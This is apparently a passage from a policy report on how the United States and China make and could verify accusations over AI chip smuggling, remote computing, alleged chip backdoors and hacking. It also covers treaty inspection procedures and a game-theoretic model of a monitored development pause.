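The United States bars the sale to China of the most advanced AI chips, including the best from Nvidia, the leading maker. Accusations that smugglers evade the ban come from officials' statements and criminal cases.

On 1 October 2026, federal agents arrested the owner of a California technology company. The Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling* (2026) describes an indictment alleging that he used false paperwork to send more than $300 million in servers to China through third countries. An FBI official added that he had allegedly sold them to the Chinese government.

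An indictment is only an accusation, but prosecutors have to show their evidence in court, where the defendant can challenge it, and they lose publicly if it fails. In *Four Federal Cases Trace $974 Million in Nvidia Chips to China*, Faisal (2026) reports that eleven people have been charged in four cases and that two of them have pleaded guilty. Prosecutors allege that in each case a front company bought the hardware, the paperwork named a buyer who never received it, and a broker in Southeast Asia sent it on to China.

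A guilty plea is much stronger evidence than a minister's speech, although some defendants plead guilty to get a lighter sentence. It shows what the smugglers did, but not that the Chinese government ordered it, and breaking an American export law is not the same as China breaking a promise.

The most prominent case had not reached that stage by late November. Megaspeed, a data-centre company based in Singapore, was accused in 2025 of shipping Nvidia chips to China. The Department of Justice (2026) said in a joint statement with the Commerce Department that investigators had opened the case in 2024 and inspected Megaspeed's premises with Singaporean officials in June 2025. The statement doesn't say what they found, and refers only to criminal conduct that "may have occurred". It also praises the leaders of both departments and compares their penalties favourably with those of the Biden administration.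 The statement is good evidence that an investigation exists but very weak evidence that Megaspeed is guilty.

Megaspeed said in December 2025 that there was "no evidence" of illicit exports. In November 2026 it announced that an American law firm would conduct a census of its chips, according to Associated Press' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang resigns after his affair raises national security concerns* (2026). The census would be fairly convincing if an outsider compared it with Nvidia's sales records and visited a random sample of the chips. Otherwise Megaspeed could choose what to show, just as an accuser can choose which satellite images to release.

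Soeriaatmadja (2026) reports, in *Indonesian police find empty server racks during raid on Megaspeed subsidiary*, that police raided the subsidiary at the FBI's request and found empty server racks and no AI chips. An inspector looking for a secret weapon usually finds nothing if the accused is innocent or has removed the evidence. An inspector looking into diverted chips, however, is checking that declared goods are still where they should be, so an empty rack is evidence for the charge, and the accused can't remove that evidence by emptying the building. The chips could also have been delayed or installed elsewhere.

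The governments of Malaysia and Singapore are also investigating, according to Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes*. Both want to keep trading technology with the United States and China, so a finding by either would be stronger corroboration than another American statement.

The best public evidence so far concerns a single rack of servers. On 30 November the Taiwanese manufacturer Gigabyte announced that it had matched the serial numbers of servers reportedly found in Shanghai to servers it had shipped to a Malaysian customer in late 2025, according to AsiaOne's *Taiwan's Gigabyte traces banned Nvidia chips reportedly in China to Malaysian customer* (2026). AFP's *Taiwan's Gigabyte Probes Reports About Nvidia Server Found in China* (2026) identifies the equipment as a GB300 rack, which holds 72 advanced Nvidia chips, in a data centre linked to Megaspeed's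 former chief executive.

Gigabyte had a reason to blame a customer, but also to deny that the servers were its own. It said it didn't know how they had reached Shanghai, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Taiwan's Gigabyte tracks down banned Nvidia chips to Malaysian customer*. Radar Digital's *Gigabyte traces Blackwell chips from China to Malaysia* (2026) adds that Chinese documents show the rack as collateral for a loan of about $14 million. A lender has reason to make sure that its collateral exists, regardless of American export controls.

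A serial number still doesn't prove where a machine is. Someone could copy a number from a rack in Malaysia, and EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) mentions relabelled goods in the American prosecutions. A visit to the Shanghai data centre would show whether the machine is there, but would need China's permission. A visit to the Malaysian customer would be easier to arrange and nearly as useful, since finding the rack missing would rule out the simplest forgery.

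### Rented chips

Chinese companies can use chips without importing them by renting computing power from data centres abroad. In November 2026 the US Commerce Department's export control office, the Bureau of Industry and Security, announced a rule restricting this in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), advanced chips now need a licence if a data centre will use them to provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China. The rule took effect on 19 November.

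Before that date, renting chips abroad might have defeated the purpose of the export controls without breaking them, so an American official who complained about it was often describing a gap in American law rather than a Chinese violation. The date also matters for future accusations, because evidence that a Chinese company rented chips in Malaysia in early 2026 wouldn't show that anyone broke the November rule.

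Claims about rented computing are harder to check than claims about smuggled chips. An inspector can count the chips in a data centre but can't tell by looking at them who is using them. The operator's contracts and usage records name the customers, but a customer may be a shell company with a hidden owner. The country that hosts the data centre can demand the contracts and company registers, so a third party could still check many of these claims without China's help.

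### China's charges

On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia over alleged backdoor risks in the H20, a weaker chip Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market. A backdoor would let someone secretly access the chip or control it remotely. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking features in exported chips, and said American experts had revealed that the technology to track Nvidia's chips and shut them down remotely was mature. It asked Nvidia to explain the risks and submit supporting material, but gave no technical evidence of a backdoor.

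Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors. On 5 August its chief security officer, David Reber, published a longer reply arguing that backdoors and kill switches would create weaknesses for hackers to exploit. Nvidia would have denied the charge whether or not it was true, because it wanted to keep selling in China. But if a backdoor were exposed, Nvidia would also lose sales everywhere else, so it had much more to lose from a false denial than a government usually does.

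China's concern had some basis. A bill introduced in the US Senate that May would have required exported AI chips to include a way to verify their location. In December 2025 Nvidia described optional software, installed by the customer, that could help data centres monitor their chips. Neither fact shows that the H20 contained a secret feature. If anything, the proposal to require tracking suggests that chips didn't already have it.

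This charge is unusual because the accuser has plenty of the chips in question. If Chinese engineers found a backdoor, they could publish a test that H20 owners could repeat, without exposing an intelligence agent. No public test has confirmed one. How much that counts against the charge depends on how easy a backdoor would be to find. As an illustration, assume that the prior probability of a backdoor is 10% and that China would certainly publish a discovery. If its engineers had a 70% chance of finding a real backdoor, their silence would lower the probability to about 3%. If they had only a 20% chance, it would fall only to about 8%. But China might keep a discovery secret to use the backdoor itself.

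On 19 October 2025 China's Ministry of State Security accused the US National Security Agency (NSA) of attacking the National Time Service Center, which keeps China's standard time. The accusation wasn't about AI, but it shows how Beijing presents hacking claims. The ministry alleged that from 2022 the NSA stole data from employees' phones through a flaw in a foreign brand's messaging service, and later used 42 hacking tools against the centre's network. A Chinese cybersecurity body published a technical analysis of the tools. The US embassy in Beijing didn't address the accusation directly, but called China the most active cyber threat to American networks.

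The technical analysis makes this charge easier to examine than the one about the H20. Outside experts can judge whether the tools it describes resemble ones the National Security Agency is known to have used. But some of the agency's tools leaked in 2016 and 2017, so a resemblance could also come from someone imitating the agency. To go much further, experts would need the original files and network records, which the centre controls.

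The charge is still quite believable, mainly because spying on foreign networks is part of the agency's job. The prior should therefore be much higher than the running example's 10%. If it were 60%, even an accuser of unknown type would raise it to 72%. Most of that confidence would come from what people already knew about the agency, and little from China's word. As with distillation, the rule is in doubt, because no treaty bans peacetime espionage in general.

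### What each side gains

The US government's accusations help justify tighter export controls and possible sanctions. They also help American AI companies, which face cheaper Chinese competitors, and security agencies, which can ask for larger budgets when they identify a threat. Individual departments may have their own reasons to make accusations. The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* reports that the new remote access rule could help the Commerce Department answer its critics.

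Beijing gains if Chinese buyers distrust Nvidia, because Chinese chipmakers then get more orders. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that China had ordered few of Nvidia's H200 chips while it developed its own, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Low orders are consistent with both a policy of favouring domestic chips and a real fear of backdoors.

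Both sides have also made accusations while negotiating. The Chinese regulator summoned Nvidia about two weeks after Washington agreed to let H20 sales resume. The American agencies published their advisory weeks before the two presidents were due to discuss AI. A state can use an accusation as a bargaining chip, or drop one that would get in the way of a deal. Bessent said that allegations of Chinese spying involving Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, did not come up when the presidents met. China had already called them groundless, according to Xinhua's *China rejects spy allegation linked to Nvidia CEO* (2026). Since American officials may have left the allegations out to protect the talks, the omission is weak evidence of whether they believed them.

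Motives can distort a finding of innocence too. *Jensen Huang reinstated at Nvidia after unanimous vote* (Orton, 2026) reports that President Trump cited the attorney general's assurance that the government had nothing showing that Huang broke the law. But Trump had publicly called for Huang's return to Nvidia and has a close relationship with him, according to *Nvidia board reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO* (Huamani and Madhani, 2026), which adds that congressional investigations continue. Others should discount the president's assurance for the same reason they discount a rival's accusation.

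None of these motives shows that a charge is false. In the running example, a faithful accuser's charge raises the probability of a violation from 10% to 64%, while a known opportunist's leaves it at 10%. A motive also doesn't affect evidence that others can check. Suppose a matching serial number is 50 times as likely if a rack was diverted as if it wasn't (again an illustrative figure). Finding one would raise the probability to 99% after the faithful accuser's charge and to 85% after the opportunist's, reducing the gap between them from 54 percentage points to 14.

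### Which charges could a third party check?

The table ranks the claims from easiest to hardest to check.

| Claim | What a third party would need | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| A particular rack of chips reached China | Serial numbers, the maker's shipping records and a visit | Copied or swapped labels |
| A Chinese company rented chips abroad | The data centre's contracts and usage records | Hidden ownership |
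| The H20 has a backdoor | Some chips and a well-equipped laboratory | A clean test can't prove there isn't one |
| The US hacked the time centre | The original files and network records | Imitation by another attacker |
| A Chinese company distilled American models on a large scale | American companies' request logs | Proxies and false accounts |
| Distillation is the core of a company's work | Its full training data and development records | Text has no serial number |

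The middle of the ranking is debatable. The backdoor claim, if true, could become the easiest to confirm once someone published a test for it. The ranking also doesn't reflect how important the claims are. A smuggled rack is the easiest to trace, but it reveals little about Chinese policy. The claim that leading Chinese companies depend on distillation matters much more to Washington and is the hardest to check.

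Training data is difficult to trace because developers can filter, translate and rewrite it. The Shanghai team used GPT-4o mini to translate the answers it had taken from o1. A developer could also delete the original data before an inspector asked for it. Because AI-written text is common online, a model may sound like Claude even if its developer never sent Claude a request. Similar wording is therefore weak evidence that a developer trained its model on Claude's answers.

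American companies could make their outputs easier to trace. The three US agencies recommend that they subtly alter their responses to suspected distillers to make them less useful as training data. A company could also plant a few harmless but unusual answers in these responses and give a neutral body a sealed list of them. Suppose it planted ten, each with a 1% chance of turning up in an unrelated model by coincidence. The chance of an unrelated model giving at least four of them would be about 1 in 500,000. Because the list was sealed beforehand, the accuser couldn't have picked the matches afterwards. Matches in the suspect's next model would still not prove who had sent the requests, since the suspect might have bought the data from a reseller or found it online.

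## How would accusations be handled under a US–China AI agreement?

The United States and China have agreed to warn each other about AI accidents, but they have no agreed procedure for making accusations. Several proposals would create one, and a recent economic model gives a rough idea of how quickly any such procedure would have to work.

### What the two governments have agreed

The two presidents agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to start talks on AI safety. China announced the talks as a formal result of the summit, but the United States did not at first issue a parallel statement, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*.

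In September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed an alert system for AI incidents. Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, reports that the proposal left out chip export controls, so it offered no way to raise a complaint about smuggled chips. Later that month, the two governments agreed to set up a communication channel for AI incidents and hold a dialogue on the technology's risks and benefits. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, and neither quoted passage mentions inspections.

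Bessent has said that either side should be able to promptly warn the other about serious incidents involving its own models. A government that sends such a warning admits to a problem, so the other has good reason to believe it. Silence is less informative, because a government may hide an incident or not know about it. By mid-November, public statements still didn't specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

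The presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for AI to remain under human control, according to Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026). Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed no major military operation should begin without human involvement, AsiaOne reported. An accuser would have trouble showing that its rival had broken this understanding, because an attack looks much the same from outside whether or not an officer approved it, and each side could decide for itself what counts as "major". The presidents are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

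As of early December 2026, the two countries have no joint inspectorate and no agreed limit on AI development that either could break.

### Who could accuse, and who would decide?

The most detailed proposal is the 2025 draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require states to move all but the smallest groups of AI chips into declared, monitored facilities. An accuser wouldn't have to prove what its rival intended, because the treaty would treat any unauthorised training above its limits as an attempt to build superintelligence. That would avoid one problem in the Lop Nur case, where even proof of a small nuclear explosion wouldn't show that China had decided to cheat.

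An accusation would go through these steps:

1. Any party may raise a concern. It notifies the accused, the treaty's executive council and the head of its technical body.
2. The accused acknowledges the notice within 36 hours and gives an explanation within five days.
3. If this doesn't resolve the matter, the accuser may ask the council for a challenge inspection. The standard of evidence is "credible information".
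4. If the council agrees, the accused must open the site within 24 hours. Until then, officials may watch the site and search people and vehicles that leave it.
5. The council decides whether there was a violation. It can require more monitoring, make the accused give up hardware, or call for sanctions.

The council would at first consist only of the United States and China, and it would act only by consensus. No rule excludes the accused from the vote, so each country could block any inspection on its own territory and any finding against itself. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, stopping an inspection takes 31 votes, and neither the accuser nor the accused can vote. That exclusion wouldn't work on a council of two, because nobody would be left to vote when one member accused the other.

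The draft has a looser rule for using force than for inspections, which need the consent of two states. A single state with "credible evidence" that another is developing superintelligence may, as a last resort, sabotage or bomb the other's data centres without the council's approval. The council reviews the attack afterwards, but the attacker could block any criticism. Yet an attack on an innocent state does far more harm than a needless inspection, so it should require much stronger evidence.

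One remedy would be to let an inspection go ahead unless both countries voted against it. The draft also allows up to 20 challenge inspections a year in any one country, and negotiators could let some of these go ahead without a vote, like the inspections allowed under New START.

A different rule could discourage tips because it requires the technical body to pass everything it receives, unfiltered, to both Washington and Beijing. A report from an American agent inside a Chinese laboratory would therefore reach the Chinese government. The draft also promises to protect whistleblowers' identities, and it's hard to see how the technical body could always follow both rules. If Carnegie and Carson are right about what makes states share intelligence, few would share it on these terms. The treaty would need an exception allowing the technical body to withhold information about a country from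 that country.

Baker and colleagues concentrate on the evidence. They describe six largely independent layers of verification:

- security features in the chips, which could log what each chip does;
- devices that intercept data passing between chips;
- sensors that measure, for example, power use, to check whether it fits the declared work;
- programmes for whistleblowers;
- interviews with staff;
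- national intelligence.

Of the verification layers, only national intelligence depends directly on a rival's word. An accusation based on it would be much stronger if it matched an anomaly in a sensor that both countries had vetted than if an ally made the same accusation. But the technical layers need more research before they can resist a determined state, whereas interviews and whistleblower programmes need little preparation. Baker and colleagues also suggest requiring several parties to approve any use of verification tools that could also serve as enforcement, such as chips that can be switched off remotely.

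An agreement could define a refusal to cooperate as a violation in itself, which would make refusals more informative. In the earlier example, the innocent state would lose 6 by opening its site and 5 by refusing. A penalty of 2 for refusing would raise the loss from refusal to 7, so the state would let inspectors in.

Shih and colleagues, a group that includes Chinese researchers, examine how to turn the aims of AI governance into concrete claims that others can check. They discuss verification based on oversight, proofs and infrastructure. An accusation also needs to make a concrete claim that others can check, or it may end in a dispute about the rule itself, as with distillation.

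A smaller step would be to build on the incident channel. IAPS's *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue* proposes a standing dialogue with technical, industry and cybersecurity representatives, including consultation and review after an incident. Either government could use a review to raise a suspicion privately, but the review would have no power to send inspectors.

### Which traces could a tip lead to?

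According to the draft treaty's commentary, intelligence services can probably find data centres with as few as 10,000 chips equivalent to Nvidia's H100, an AI chip introduced in 2022. It is unclear whether they could find one with 1,000, and finding one with fewer than 100 may be quite difficult.

Even a small site could break the rules quickly. According to the commentary, 16 H100s would take about two years to reach the draft's limit of 10²⁴ operations. At the same efficiency, 2,000 would take about six days. Even if the council decided instantly, the accused would have only those six days to explain itself and open the site before the site could reach the limit. But the limit is deliberately low. DeepSeek's R1 model took about four times as many operations, which would take 2,000 chips more than three weeks.

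Inspectors following a tip would look for several kinds of trace, some of which could disappear before they arrived.

| Trace | What it could show | How quickly it could vanish | What might remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power use and heat | That a building is running many chips | Minutes, if the operator switches them off | Earlier satellite images, electricity records |
| Logs | What the chips were doing | Minutes, if the operator can delete them | Copies elsewhere, logs held by tamper-resistant devices |
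| Chips | The size of the cluster | A day or two for a small site | Cooling pipes, heavy power cables, the maker's records |
| Staff | Who did the work, and why | Days, if the state moves or coaches them | Memories, travel and employment records |

Based on these rough time estimates, the inspectorate should probably collect satellite images first, then secure the logs, and leave interviews until later.

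An agreement can also make a clean-up itself a violation. Under the draft, states would update a register of their declared clusters at least every 90 days, with chip serial numbers where available. They would also give 14 days' notice before moving AI chips. Broken chips would count as working until their destruction was certified, so an accused state couldn't explain missing chips by saying it had scrapped them. These rules would help less with chips hidden before the treaty began, which would never have been on the register, though the maker's sales records might still show who bought them.

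Interviews also have a weakness, because the draft lets the researcher's home state oversee them to prevent misconduct. A researcher who knows about a secret project is unlikely to reveal it in front of an official from the government that runs it. Routine interviews with many researchers would at least make it harder for that government to tell who had talked.

### Gan's model of a pause

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two countries that agree to stop making their AI systems more capable when one is six months ahead. If the leader stopped alone, the follower would take about 12 months to catch up, because 81% of its progress at first comes from ideas that spread from the leader, and it has less left to learn as the gap closes.

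Each country ends up with one of four payoffs. The numbers are illustrative, and Gan says there is no evidence to guide the choice of some of the values behind them.

| Outcome for a country | Symbol | Payoff |
|---|---|---|
| It advances secretly and the other doesn't respond | *T* | 3.2 |
| Both pause | *C* | 2.5 |
| Both race | *R* | 1.0 |
| It keeps waiting while the other advances | *S* | 0.6 |

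Gan calculates these payoffs by giving each country 1 for surviving and 4 for controlling the technology. The countries split the 4 equally unless only one advances. The chance of catastrophe is 10% if both pause, 20% if one advances and 40% if both do. Developing AI subtracts 0.8 from a country's payoff, and pausing subtracts 0.2. If both advance, for example, each country's payoff is 0.6 × (1 + 2) − 0.8 = 1.0.

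The game runs as follows:

1. The countries agree on a level of monitoring, *m*, which is the average number of findings a month that it would produce if one of them were cheating. Each pays 27 × *m* for it.
2. Each country pauses or secretly advances.
3. If one advances, the other has a response window of *w* months in which a finding is still useful. For the follower's cheating, this is the time the follower needs to catch up, minus the time the leader needs to restart.
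4. If a finding arrives in time, the other country restarts and both get *R*. If not, the cheat gets *T*.

The chance that no finding arrives within the window is *e*^(−*mw*). A country therefore gains nothing by cheating if

*C* ≥ *R* + *e*^(−*mw*) × (*T* − *R*), which means *m* ≥ ξ / *w*, where ξ = ln[(*T* − *R*) / (*C* − *R*)]

With these payoffs, ξ is ln(2.2 / 1.5) = 0.383. When the pause begins, *w* is 12 months, so deterrence needs at least 0.383 / 12 = 0.0319 findings a month.

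The countries will also refuse monitoring that costs more than they gain by cooperating instead of racing. If η is the cost of one unit of monitoring, here 27, then

*m* ≤ (*C* − *R*) / η = 1.5 / 27 = 0.0556

An agreement is possible at the start because 0.0319 is less than 0.0556. But both countries keep adding computing power during the pause, even though neither is allowed to use it to advance, so a follower that starts cheating later can catch up faster.

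| Month of the pause | Response window | Findings needed per month | Within the 0.0556 limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 months | 0.0319 | Yes |
| 6 | 10.3 months | 0.0374 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.6 months | 0.0445 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.1 months | 0.0539 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.7 months | 0.0667 | No |

The two limits meet at month 18.9, when the window has shrunk to 6.89 months. After that, cooperation can no longer be sustained, even though neither country has cheated and the gap between them hasn't changed.

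The date when cooperation ends depends heavily on the illustrative inputs. Halving the cost of monitoring moves it to month 31.8, and doubling the cost rules out an agreement from the start. A follower six months behind but with as much computing power as the leader could catch up in 4.4 months, so no agreement would be possible at the original monitoring cost. If both countries also did the same safety research during the pause, and could verify this, cooperation would last until month 25.5.

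At 0.0319 findings a month, a secret advance has only a 32% chance of being discovered within a year. That is enough to deter cheating in this model because a country that gets caught loses much more than it could have gained. Limiting a cheat's chance of success to 10% would require 0.19 findings a month, more than three times what either country would pay for.

Gan assumes that the other country would restart after a finding, and how useful a finding is depends partly on that assumption. It holds with the payoffs above, since restarting gives that country 1.0 and not restarting gives it 0.6. But Gan bases parts of the model on a scenario in which racing leads to catastrophe 80% of the time. If governments accepted that figure, the leader would rather keep waiting than race, so no finding would deter the follower. The threat to restart would become believable only after 6.1 months of safety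 research, and cooperation could then be sustained only until month 10.4.

The second assumption is that a country has lost as soon as its rival passes the point where development paused. In Gan's scenario, a leader that waited out the full 36 months would still reach the most advanced AI first. A secret advance would therefore be decisive only if a temporary lead were useful in itself, for example in a conflict.

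### When findings are slow or uncertain

Gan assumes that findings are always true and that everyone accepts them. In practice, someone reports a tip, and inspectors have to decide whether to act on it, then visit the site and find proof.

Suppose inspectors act on 80% of tips and confirm 70% of those, so that 56% of tips become findings. To get 0.0319 findings a month, the countries need 0.0319 / 0.56 = 0.057 tips a month. That is slightly more than the 0.0556 they would pay for, so the agreement fails on the first day.

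This calculation assumes that

- the countries pay for tips at the price Gan sets for findings;
- every tip concerns a real violation;
- a tip that inspectors ignore or fail to confirm is of no further use;
- no tip makes another more or less likely to succeed.

The margin is very small. If 58% of tips became findings, the agreement could begin, though it wouldn't last long. The result therefore mainly shows that Gan's example leaves little room for imperfect inspections. Inspectors who could return to a site would do better, and a secret programme large enough to catch up with the leader should be easier to find than a single building.

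Judging an accusation and restarting both take time from the same window. The table below shows the last month in which cooperation can be sustained. The first row is Gan's, and the others use the same formula and give approximate dates.

| Share of tips that become findings | No delay | One month to judge | Two months to judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 18.9 | 14.8 | 10.9 |
| 80% | 12 | 8 | 5 |
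| 70% | 7 | 4 | Less than 1 |
| 56% | Never | Never | Never |

The window shrinks by about a quarter of a month each month, so each month of delay shortens the agreement by about four months. Inspectors took nearly five months to reach Turquzabad after Netanyahu's speech. A five-month delay would end cooperation within the first month, even if every tip led to a finding.

Governments could avoid the delay by restarting as soon as they heard an accusation, but then a single false accusation would end the agreement. Suppose opportunists make one false charge a month, inspectors wrongly confirm 1% of them, and any finding sets off a race. With inspections, the chance that a false finding ends the agreement within a year is about 11%. Without inspections, the agreement would last about a month. The risk of a false finding reduces the value of monitoring to the countries from 0.0556 to 0.0492,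 and cooperation can be sustained until about month 15, assuming that false findings are just as likely when someone is cheating.

A false charge could also give the accuser an excuse to restart. If the accused stayed paused while it tried to disprove the charge, the accuser would gain a head start. An agreement could prevent this by letting each country restart if the other does.

### Following one tip

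Suppose an accuser learns that about 2,000 AI chips are running in an undeclared hall in a rival's industrial park. The probabilities below are illustrative, and most come from the running example.

The accuser first goes privately to the inspectorate, names the hall, describes what inspectors should find there, and says which results would lead it to withdraw the charge. The accusation also uses up one of the accuser's inspection requests for the year, which gives it a reason not to name sites at random. If the inspectorate doesn't know whether the accuser is faithful or an opportunist, the accusation raises its estimate of the probability of a violation from 10% to 16%.

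That may not be enough to justify a visit. An AI data centre contains valuable secrets, and in the earlier example the risk of exposing them raised the threshold for an inspection from 12.5% to 30%. The inspectorate therefore spends a few days checking what it can from outside, before the accused hears of the tip. With cooling, 2,000 H100s use about 3 megawatts, which an ordinary factory might use too. If satellite images show steady heat day and night, and this is five times as likely with a hidden data centre in the hall as without one, the probability rises to 49%.

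This step works only if the heat is new information. If the accuser chose the hall because of that heat, the inspectorate would count the same evidence twice.

The inspectorate then notifies the accused, still in private. The accused says the hall is a battery factory. The denial alone changes nothing, but the accused may be able to show contracts or deliveries that inspectors can check. Under the draft treaty, officials may search vehicles leaving the site only once the council has ordered an inspection. The accused would have at least five days before that to move the chips. Watching the exits from the day of the notice would be better.

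The accused may refuse to open the hall, or it may offer managed access, which lowers the inspectors' chance of finding a violation from 70% to 40%. The table shows how likely the inspectorate would think a violation is after each result.

| News | Probability of a violation |
|---|---|
| Before the tip | 10% |
| The accuser names the hall | 16% |
| Satellites show steady heat | 49% |
| The accused refuses a visit (half of innocent states would too) | 66% |
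| Inspectors visit under managed access and find nothing | 37% |
| Inspectors visit under managed access and find the chips | 97% |

If inspectors find the chips, they record the serial numbers, preserve the logs and report to both governments. The probability that the accused cheated is then well above 80%, the threshold for leaving the agreement in the running example, although the parties might prefer to have the chips removed instead. The accused could claim that someone planted the chips. But 2,000 H100s cost more than $60 million at mid-2025 prices, and a saboteur would have had to install them and run them for weeks without anyone noticing.

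If inspectors find nothing, the inspectorate should report only that it found no chips in the parts of the hall it saw. The probability that the charge is true would then be 37%, still higher than before the tip, so a second visit or interviews with staff would be justified. Penalising the accuser at this point would be unfair, because a visit with only a 40% chance of finding the chips would miss most real violations. If the accused had time to move the chips, reducing the inspectors' chance to 20%, a clean visit would lower the probability only from 49% to 43%.

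The whole procedure could take about two weeks. In Gan's model, a delay that long would move the last supportable date from month 18.9 to about month 17.

### Spying, unequal intelligence and vetoes

Inspectors who can tell what a data centre is doing may also learn how to build a better model. Even talks raise this concern. In *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026), former officials argue that the AI safety dialogue would give Washington valuable insight into Beijing's advances and vulnerabilities, which gives Beijing a reason to be careful about what it says there.

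Gan's monitoring cost covers only resources, not lost secrets. At the start of the pause, each country gains 1.5 by cooperating, and monitoring uses up 0.86 of that. If monitoring also exposed secrets worth more than the remaining 0.64, the country would prefer to race. Devices that check a declared claim without revealing the AI model or its data would therefore help make an agreement possible. They would be of little use at an undeclared site, which inspectors would have to enter.

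The two countries may also differ in how well they can detect each other's violations. Suppose the United States could detect a secret Chinese advance at a rate of 0.05 a month, but China could detect an American one at a rate of only 0.02. With a 12-month window, cheating would bring China an average payoff of 2.2 and the United States 2.7, compared with 2.5 from cooperating. The United States would gain by cheating, so China would have no reason to sign. Better American intelligence wouldn't solve this problem, because the United States can't be expected to report its own violations.

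Beijing would need evidence about the United States that doesn't depend on Chinese spies. The inspectorate could provide some by making a guaranteed number of random visits in each country, and whistleblowers could provide more. The draft treaty would oblige parties to offer whistleblowers asylum. This would help whichever country had the weaker intelligence service, though a government might see it as an invitation to its scientists to defect.

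The last objection, for which there is plenty of evidence, is that neither the US nor China will let anyone else judge it. For example, Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The draft treaty allows for this reluctance by giving each country a veto.

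However, deterrence in Gan's model doesn't require a judge. The only penalty for cheating is that the other country restarts its own programme, and it can do that without a vote. It needs to be sure enough that its rival cheated to give up an agreement it values. A veto over the formal verdict would therefore do limited harm, as long as inspectors could report what they saw to both governments. A veto over inspectors' access would do much more harm, because each country would then have to rely on its own intelligence alone to decide whether to restart.
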